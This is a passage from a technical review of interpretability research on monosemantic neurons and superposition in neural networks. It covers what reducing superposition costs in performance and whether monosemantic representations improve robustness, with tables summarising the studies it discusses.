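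The 1% figure depends on how well one can read **w**. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model would affect its output. The lens averages this estimate over many tokens and expresses the result as a list of words. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some tokens add a lot of noise to this average, and that discarding them improves the readings. Noise could make mixing look more common by adding unrelated words to the list, or rarer by hiding a second concept.

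The pair also examined how models store facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many related neurons rather than a pattern of unrelated ones, much as "large", "grey" and "trunk" together suggest an elephant, though this is still a problem for anyone who wants one neuron per fact.

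### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues give another reason why researchers may have underrated neurons. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders often used the output of the MLP layer, after the outgoing weights had already combined the neurons. The axes of that output are not neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on each axis separately. When they used the neurons' activations instead, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

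In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced the full model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating those 200 almost removed it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

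The task is narrow, which helps explain why 200 neurons are enough here when inneratom-ai found that models need tens of thousands or more on every token. The score compares only two forms of a verb, so the circuit doesn't have to identify which verb fits or what the sentence is about. The neuron count also understates the circuit's size. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep over 80% of the model's preference, while the clearest circuit in the weight-sparse models had nine connections.

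Their second example is a circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers traced 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the answer as expected for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

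These interventions are good evidence that the groups do what their names suggest, but weaker evidence that the neurons in them are monosemantic. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that an automated tool had labelled "primarily Houston", and the "say Austin" group contains one labelled "words ending in 'un'". Either the labels are incomplete or the neurons have other roles too. The 23 neurons were also the ones with the clearest descriptions, so we can't infer from them how clear the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

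### Doubts about the percentages

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers think even that goes too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, says people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because knowing the main job of 90% of neurons would not explain how millions of them work together.

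People and language models also often find patterns where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which standard interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a flawed analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An estimate that 90% of neurons are monosemantic should therefore be compared with a baseline that ought to score low, such as an untrained network or random combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random directions in their analysis of modes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

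The choice of text could also change the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, so the Goodfire results should be tested on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one meaning in ordinary text might have another in these inputs. This would barely affect average loss if the unusual inputs were rare in the test data.

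### What a survey of neurons can show about necessity

A survey can refute the claim that good language models need mostly polysemantic neurons by finding a single model that performs well with mostly monosemantic ones. Qwen3-32B is such a model if Cammarata's estimate holds up for whole neurons and not just for poles.

Measuring how monosemantic neurons are in an ordinarily trained network can't show whether the remaining polysemantic neurons are necessary. They may be accidents of training, or they may perform computations that the model could not fit in any other way. Ablating them would not settle this either, because a model trained with polysemantic neurons will usually depend on them. Its loss would rise even if another model of the same size could have learned to do without them.

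A survey of neurons also leaves out the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, even in models that are short of capacity, because the stream needs compression more and because correcting the interference from superposition everywhere would probably take more capacity than the superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that when Bushnaq and colleagues broke a model's weights into simple pieces, they found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than neurons. If the layers were computing many more features than they had neurons, the method should have found more pieces, unless it merged or missed some. On this view, ordinary training normally produces clean neurons and a mixed residual stream, without polysemanticity having to move from one to the other.

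To find out whether mixing is necessary, researchers have to train networks that differ in how much they mix and compare their performance. The retrained InceptionV1 allows such a comparison, but the language models of 2023 and 2026 do not because they also differ in size, data and architecture. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may have let models hold more features while keeping activity sparse. Researchers could test this by training two language models of the same size on the same data, one with gated neurons and one without, and having people rate the neurons without knowing which model they came from. If the gated model had fewer mixed neurons and predicted text at least as well, the extra mixing in the other model would have been unnecessary.

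## What reducing superposition costs in performance

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied the amount of superposition in toy networks while keeping the width and the data fixed. They found that networks with more superposition had a lower loss, and they argue that superposition helps explain scaling laws, the regular way language models improve as they grow.

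### Turning superposition up and down

The network is a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with up to 10,240 features and a hidden layer of *m* dimensions. Some features are much more common than others. In the main experiments, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/*i*^α, so a larger α makes the rare features rarer.

The researchers controlled superposition with weight decay. Storing a rare feature reduces the training loss only slightly, so decay erases its weights, and the network stores only about the *m* most common features. To get more superposition, they replaced decay with a term that pushes the length of every feature's vector towards 1. The network then stores all the features in overlapping directions.

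With weak superposition, the loss comes from features that the network ignores, and equals the sum of their probabilities times 4/3, the mean square of a feature's value when present. If α is above 1 and features far outnumber the network's *m* dimensions, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α − 1). With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two directions in *m* dimensions is typically about 1/*m*, and the loss falls at the same rate, or faster if α is above about 1.5. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in experiments and can explain its two extremes, but they have not solved the model.

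Suppose there are 10,240 features, α is 1.2 and the width doubles from 100 to 200. The features outside the top 100 account for 25.0% of all occurrences, and those outside the top 200 for 19.6%. Without superposition, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 21%. (The formula above gives only 13% because it assumes an unlimited supply of rarer features.) With strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss, which would take a width of about 600 without superposition.

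As in the original toy model, the hidden dimensions resemble the residual stream more than MLP neurons. A transformer could benefit from superposition in its residual stream even if each of its neurons had a single meaning. The experiment therefore suggests that removing superposition from the residual stream would hurt performance substantially, but it provides little evidence about how much performance would drop if neurons were monosemantic.

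### Language models and the 1/*m* rule

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues examined the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. They treated every token as a feature and concluded that the models use strong superposition, because more than 50,000 tokens must fit into at most a few thousand dimensions and no token's vector was close to zero. In four families of open models, the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*.

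They then fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a*, and found *a* to be 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width would remove about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size. In practice, wider models are also deeper. In the Chinchilla models, a series used to study scaling, models twice as wide had nearly six times as many parameters.

The match is encouraging, but superposition may not be the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis measured only the head, not the layers before it. Liu and colleagues also mention an older theory that predicts the same 1/*m* rule without superposition, attributing it to many parameters doing the same job with independent errors. None of the language models in the comparison was trained to have less superposition, so the fit can't show how much worse such a model would be.

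### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

If mixing features helps a network, training it to have fewer monosemantic neurons might improve it. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning from Emergence* after noticing that ablating a neuron for French harmed small language models more than large ones. They hypothesized that large models perform better partly because they rely less on monosemantic neurons. The ablation result could also mean that a large model has several monosemantic neurons for French, so losing one matters less.

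They needed a measure that was quick enough to use during training, so they scored each activation *z* by

φ = (*z* − *z̄*)²/*S*²

where *z̄* and *S*² are the mean and variance of the neuron's earlier activations. A high score means that the neuron is responding in an unusual way. For a neuron that is on for a fraction *p* of inputs and otherwise off, the score when it is on is (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 1%, this is 99, whether the neuron responds to one topic or to ten unrelated topics that each make up 0.1% of the text. The score therefore measures how rarely a neuron is active, not how many meanings it has.

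The method replaces the highest-scoring activations with the neuron's mean, so that later layers learn to work without them. It also reverses the training signal to the neuron. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and an activation of 7 for "cat". The later layers receive 1 and predict badly, which produces a training signal to raise the value. The reversal makes this signal lower the neuron's own activation from 7 to 6, when it could otherwise have raised it to 8.

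| Task | Original | Suppression, one neuron at a time | Suppression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, BERT (average score) | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Image recognition, largest Swin model (accuracy) | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Rainfall forecasting (squared error, lower is better) | 309.96 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

The gains are small, and most of the gain in rainfall forecasting appeared only after tuning over 25 combinations of settings. The *p*-values for the tuned method ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. For BERT, a 2018 language model, the team compared its results with the originally published scores instead of retraining the baseline, so differences in the training setup could explain some of the improvement.

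It is also unclear how much the method changed the neurons. After one training step, φ fell by an average of 0.013%, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to a low learning rate. In BERT and the image models, they applied the method after attention layers, so it did not act directly on the MLP neurons that most other studies examine.

### Encouraging them instead

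Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first questioned the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. Using an indirect measure based on neurons' biases and input weights, they found no consistent trend with size. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the medium one.

They then changed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. Their version adds a penalty

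|*ZZ*ᵀ − *I*|²

where each row of *Z* holds the activations for one input, scaled to length 1, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the activation vectors of different inputs are all at right angles. The researchers applied it to one layer at a time and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the model's answers met the criteria of three tests, which covered toxicity, reframing negative thoughts, and sycophancy. The table shows the average share of answers that did.

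| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 33.6% | 37.0% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 55.8% | 52.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 49.2% | 50.9% | 53.0% |

The decorrelation penalty beat ordinary DPO in all nine combinations of model and test. But the results depended heavily on which layer the penalty was applied to, and the best layer differed between tests. If the team chose the layer using the same test questions, the benefit shown in the table is too large.

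The penalty also increased the variance across activations in the deeper layers, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that fewer neurons were strongly active. Variance is a rough measure of this, because it also rises if all activations grow by the same factor. Yan and colleagues think the scores improved because the penalty makes the model use more varied features, which keeps DPO from overfitting. The penalty could do this without making any neuron more monosemantic.

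### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

Both teams say they changed monosemanticity, but their measures can disagree about the same network. Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to distinguish four equally common inputs. It could give each input its own neuron, or it could use these patterns:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
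| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The vectors for any two inputs are at right angles in both arrangements, so the decorrelation penalty is the same for both. Yet in the second arrangement, no neuron identifies a single input. The score φ is 3 for an active neuron in the first arrangement and 1 for neurons 2 to 4 in the second, where neuron 1 never changes. A network could therefore satisfy both teams at once, with low φ scores and perfectly decorrelated inputs.

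The two results are compatible because they concern different measures, models and stages of training. Neither establishes whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance. Both methods also regularize training, discouraging a network from relying too much on a few patterns in its data, and regularization often improves performance by itself.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, responded to criticism of φ by testing it on neurons that a separate method had linked to single features. These neurons scored much higher on text containing their feature than on other text, and higher than randomly chosen neurons did on their own best feature. This shows that φ can detect a neuron responding to a known feature, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to that feature.

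The team also found that, across six sizes of Pythia, larger models were less monosemantic. One of the team's tests compares a neuron's scores on its best label, such as French, with its scores on all text. If there were nine equally common languages, a neuron active on all French text would get 0.89 on this test. A neuron for French legal documents, active on a tenth of French text, would get only 0.09, although it is no less monosemantic. If neurons in larger models represent narrower concepts, as Cammarata found in image models, they could look more polysemantic on this test even if they aren't.

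The follow-up also trained Pythia models from scratch, for a tenth of the usual number of steps, using a penalty to suppress the highest-scoring 2% of units in two middle layers. Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose by about one percentage point at each of the three model sizes tested. Dropout of random units gave the same average at 410 million parameters and a smaller improvement at 2.8 billion. This is some evidence that targeting high-scoring units helps, but the advantage over random choice is small and inconsistent. The penalty acted on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are part of the residual stream, so the experiment again does not show what happens when MLP neurons become less monosemantic.

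### What the training methods cost

Methods that aim for cleaner units give more direct evidence, but their performance losses are hard to compare because researchers hold different things constant. A method can use few parameters but a lot of computation, or the reverse.

| Training method | Reported cost | What was held equal |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Performs like a model 30–50% smaller, or about the same size with an extra LayerNorm | Parameters |
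| Negative starting biases, in wide toy networks | None | Parameters |
| Mild L1 penalty on activations | 0.2 points of average accuracy | Parameters |
| Monet | 0.6–2.1 points of average accuracy | Parameters, approximately |
| TopK on the residual stream | Loss higher by 0.22–0.24 | Width and depth |
| TopK on MLP neurons, eight active | Eight times as many neurons | Loss |
| MoE-X | None, with lower perplexity than the dense model | Neither, as it used 45% more parameters per token |
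| Experts consisting of one linear neuron | Little or none | Training computation |
| Weights almost all zero | 100–1,000 times the computation | Ability |

The methods also differ in how much more monosemantic they make the units, so the one that reduces performance least does not necessarily offer the best trade-off. The study of the mild L1 penalty, for example, did not test what the neurons responded to.

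Models with sparse weights take extra compute to run, partly because the engineering is unfinished. Hardware that skipped the zeros could remove much of that extra compute, but better hardware would not improve the predictions of a model that is worse than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.

Reducing polysemanticity sometimes coincides with better performance. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) splits neurons into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. On logic tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, especially when many features had to share neurons. Adding neurons without adding nonzero weights also raised accuracy in image networks and other classifiers. This fits the theoretical point that sharing neurons helps much less when connections are the scarce resource. But random splits gave similar gains,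 so much of the improvement may come from having more neurons, regardless of which features they separate.

### From a higher loss to necessity

A constraint that reduces superposition may also make training harder or remove something else, so a drop in performance does not show that the network needed superposition. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, moderate weight decay left the toy network with about one feature per dimension, but very strong decay also erased features that could have had a dimension to themselves. Comparing a network trained with very strong decay to one with strong superposition would therefore overstate the benefit of superposition. The same problem arises with SoLU in language models, because it is unclear how the extra LayerNorm restored performance.

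Even a constraint with no side effects would show only that superposition helps a network of a given size. The toy network with 100 dimensions could halve its loss by growing to 200 dimensions with superposition, or reach the same loss without superposition by growing to about 600. Whether the extra width would be practical in a language model depends on how many useful features there are and how rare they are, which no one knows.

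Superposition might also affect how fast a network learns. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial learning task in which the loss fell much faster during training when features had to share dimensions, with an exponent up to ten times larger. This means that anyone comparing two networks after the same number of training steps could mistake slower learning for a worse final solution. No one has shown a similar effect in language models.

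One way to separate these explanations would be to remove the constraint late in training, as Jermyn and colleagues did in their toy networks. If a language model's loss then fell to the ordinary level while its neurons stayed monosemantic, that would show the constraint had been obstructing training. If the neurons became polysemantic again as the loss fell, and models kept monosemantic never caught up even with longer training, that would be much better evidence that a model of that size benefits from mixing features.

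## Whether monosemantic representations are more robust and generalize better

A robust network still gives the right answer when its input is noisy, some of its training labels are wrong, or someone alters an input to mislead it. Several researchers argue that monosemantic representations make networks more robust and help them generalize to new examples. If each feature has its own dimension, a disturbance to one feature should not affect the others. If these researchers are right, the benefits could offset some of the performance lost through monosemantic training.

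### How pushing one feature changes another

Suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, along the directions

**v**₁ = (1, 0), **v**₂ = (0, 1), **v**₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

and reads each class by multiplying the hidden vector by that class's direction. An input with evidence of 0.50 for class 1, 0.55 for class 2 and none for class 3 gives the hidden vector (0.50, 0.55), so class 2 wins. Adding just 0.1 of evidence for class 3 moves the vector to about (0.57, 0.48). Class 1 now wins, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If the three directions were at right angles, the same push would change only the reading for class 3.

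The arrangement of the features also matters. If **v**₃ were (0.71, 0.71), the push would raise the readings for classes 1 and 2 equally, so it could not reverse their order. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses these two arrangements to show that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which attacks work.

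An attacker can also push many features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. A push of length 0.1, spread evenly over them, moves each by 0.01. If all the effects on the target have the same sign, its value changes by 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, as much as if the attacker had pushed the target directly. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the change is typically about 0.01. Superposition can therefore cause little interference on ordinary inputs and still leave a network open to attack.

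This argument concerns overlapping features, not polysemantic neurons. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the directions of a linear model together leaves the best attack unchanged. This kind of attack has no overlap to exploit when polysemantic neurons carry features at right angles, as in the earlier example of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

### Attacks on toy networks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network fail. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model became more vulnerable to such changes as superposition increased. According to Shi and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled for changes up to a tenth as large as the average input. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this result to real networks, because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

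Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with more conventional attacks on 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability generally rose, but it dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, so it varies superposition only indirectly. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make attacks harder, which would mean they underestimated the effect of superposition.

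Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition more directly, by changing how many classes had to share a small hidden layer. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to name the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they knew whether the network had made a mistake or the attack had changed the correct answer. The table shows the proportion of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack.

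| Width of hidden layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but this can't explain the whole decline, because the network was right only 11.1% of the time with eight classes in two dimensions, compared with 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In a separate test with one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

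The attacks also closely followed the overlaps between classes. Their cosine similarity with the theoretically best attack was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. The researchers could predict the attacks from the directions, much as Gao and colleagues could predict from their readable bracket circuit that long lists would mislead their model.

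These controls are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. They don't show how much of the vulnerability of large networks it explains.

### Larger networks and adversarial training

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step of image-recognition transformers. One attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions.

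But reducing the overlap did not make these networks much more robust. Shi and colleagues note that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Features may still have overlapped in earlier layers, or the attacks may have exploited something other than overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

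Other evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis found that this reduced superposition in their toy networks. They also compared versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, that others had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But those activations might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet18, so this experiment can't show that less superposition made it more robust.

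Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share *p* of the total activity and estimated an effective number of features:

*F* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Four equally active features give an *F* of 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. After adversarial training, *F* rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in some that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. A higher *F* doesn't necessarily mean more overlap, because a wide layer may have enough dimensions to represent the extra features separately. But the increases contradict the prediction that robust networks always represent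 fewer features.

Even when superposition falls, reduced interference may not explain the network's robustness. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) reproduced Gorton and Lewis's toy result and found that adversarially trained networks dropped more features. In a second experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones, even when an ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarially trained networks have less superposition because they drop fragile features.

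The second experiment made this outcome very likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the allowed attacks had a length of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 (calculated from the published settings), so an attack could easily be much larger than any weak feature. Still, the experiment shows that robustness and superposition can change together because the network represents less, in which case it becomes more robust but loses information.

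### Wrong labels, noisy images and few examples

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim of practical benefits. It starts with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give altered copies of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. It then obtains more monosemantic features either by adding a ReLU to the representation during training, which is called non-negative contrastive learning, or by training a sparse autoencoder on the finished network's output.

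They then replaced some of the labels with wrong ones and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled images from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The monosemantic features gave no advantage when the labels were correct but a large one when most were wrong. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, non-negative training lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with correct labels and raised it by 9.2 points when 90% of the labels were wrong. Both methods also improved accuracy on images with added noise, and the advantage grew with the noise.

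Zhang and colleagues then continued training the whole image network, with or without the non-negative constraint. With only 10% of the training images, the constraint raised accuracy on new images by 3.9 points and lowered it on the training images, which suggests that the constrained network memorized less. With wrong labels, the gain on new images was up to 11.9 points.

For language models, they modified LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Their version, MonoLoRA, puts ReLUs around these matrices. They continued training Llama 2 7B Chat with each method and scored how harmful its answers became, with lower scores being safer.

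| Training task | Method | Task score | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | LoRA | 92.8 | 7.90 |
| Classifying sentiment | MonoLoRA | 94.8 | 3.53 |
| Following instructions | LoRA | 14.1 | 6.12 |
| Following instructions | MonoLoRA | 14.5 | 6.04 |

The model's harm score was 4.83 before this training. MonoLoRA made a large difference to safety after sentiment training but almost none after instruction training. A second safety test showed only small improvements in both cases. The researchers measured how many of the added activations were zero, not how many meanings they had, so the results are evidence about sparse updates rather than monosemantic ones.

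### Could something else explain the gains?

Both ways of making the image features monosemantic also made them sparser, and sparsity can limit overfitting by itself.

The measure of monosemanticity in the image experiments also favoured units that match a class. It was the share of the images activating a unit that came from the unit's most common class, so a unit for fur would score poorly even though it has one meaning. Units that each match a class should help when labels are unreliable, because the classifier has less to learn.

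Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one dimension. The task is to decide which feature is larger. A monosemantic unit represents *x*₁, and a polysemantic one represents *x*₁ − *x*₂. Each unit's score is the distance between its average activations for the two classes, divided by the product of the standard deviations within the classes. The polysemantic unit scores better when the labels are correct but worse when at least 25% of them are wrong.

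This score is a poor guide to accuracy. Halving a unit's activations doubles the score without changing what a classifier can learn from it. The sign of the polysemantic unit, *x*₁ − *x*₂, shows which feature is larger, so a classifier given enough examples can learn to be right almost every time from that unit, even if 40% of the labels are wrong. From *x*₁ alone, it can be right only about three-quarters of the time. Monosemantic features may still help when examples are scarce, but this argument doesn't establish that.

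*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found no general benefit in a much wider test on language models. It compared classifiers trained on a model's ordinary activations with classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features, using 113 datasets. The tests covered small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed inputs, such as text in another language. The autoencoder features helped on some datasets but did not improve average performance in any of these settings. The ordinary classifiers had tuned regularization, which may have left less for sparse features to add. The results don't rule out a benefit from training the network itself to be monosemantic.

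Features extracted after training may be easier to disturb than the model they describe. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the input could alter which autoencoder features were active without notably changing the language model's activations.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, trained image networks to have units that were more or less selective for particular classes. More selective networks resisted adversarial attacks better but were more vulnerable to naturalistic image corruption. A later paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), adds that increasing selectivity had significantly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, while reducing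 it had done little harm. Class selectivity is not the same as monosemanticity, but these results conflict with the idea that more specialized units improve robustness in general.

Shared codes can also protect a network if they are redundant. The redundant code that Marshall and Kirchner linked to noise can survive the loss of any one neuron, whereas a feature carried by a single neuron disappears if that neuron fails. Mixing alone does not provide this protection. Shi and colleagues describe a model of brain cells in which, with noise added, averaging each cell's responses to two stimuli made the stimuli harder to recover than halving the strength of the responses did.

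### Isolating monosemanticity as the cause

An easy first test would be to apply a random rotation to the features from non-negative training before training the linear classifier. Rotation makes the units polysemantic but preserves the distances and angles between images. A linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent from zero weights would make the same predictions with or without the rotation. Any advantage it gets from these features must therefore come from how the images are arranged in the space, such as in tighter clusters, and not from monosemantic units. With an L1 penalty or the Adam optimizer, training depends on the choice of axes, so the test could show whether monosemantic units help.

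Testing whether overlap between features matters would require training networks of the same width on the same data, with different amounts of overlap. Shi and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that reducing overlap at fixed capacity improves robustness while preserving performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest constraining superposition with softmax linear units and measuring robustness. The experiment would also have to check that the constraint reduced overlap, since an extra LayerNorm could restore faint mixed features.

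The networks being compared should be equally accurate on ordinary inputs and represent the same features, because a network that drops fragile features could look robust without separating the others better. Another comparison network should have equally sparse activations but more overlap between features, to separate the effect of monosemanticity from that of sparsity. Researchers would need to design attacks for each network separately, since an attack that exploits one network's overlaps may fail on another whose features are merely arranged differently. In toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when training left the arrangement of features free, and 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.
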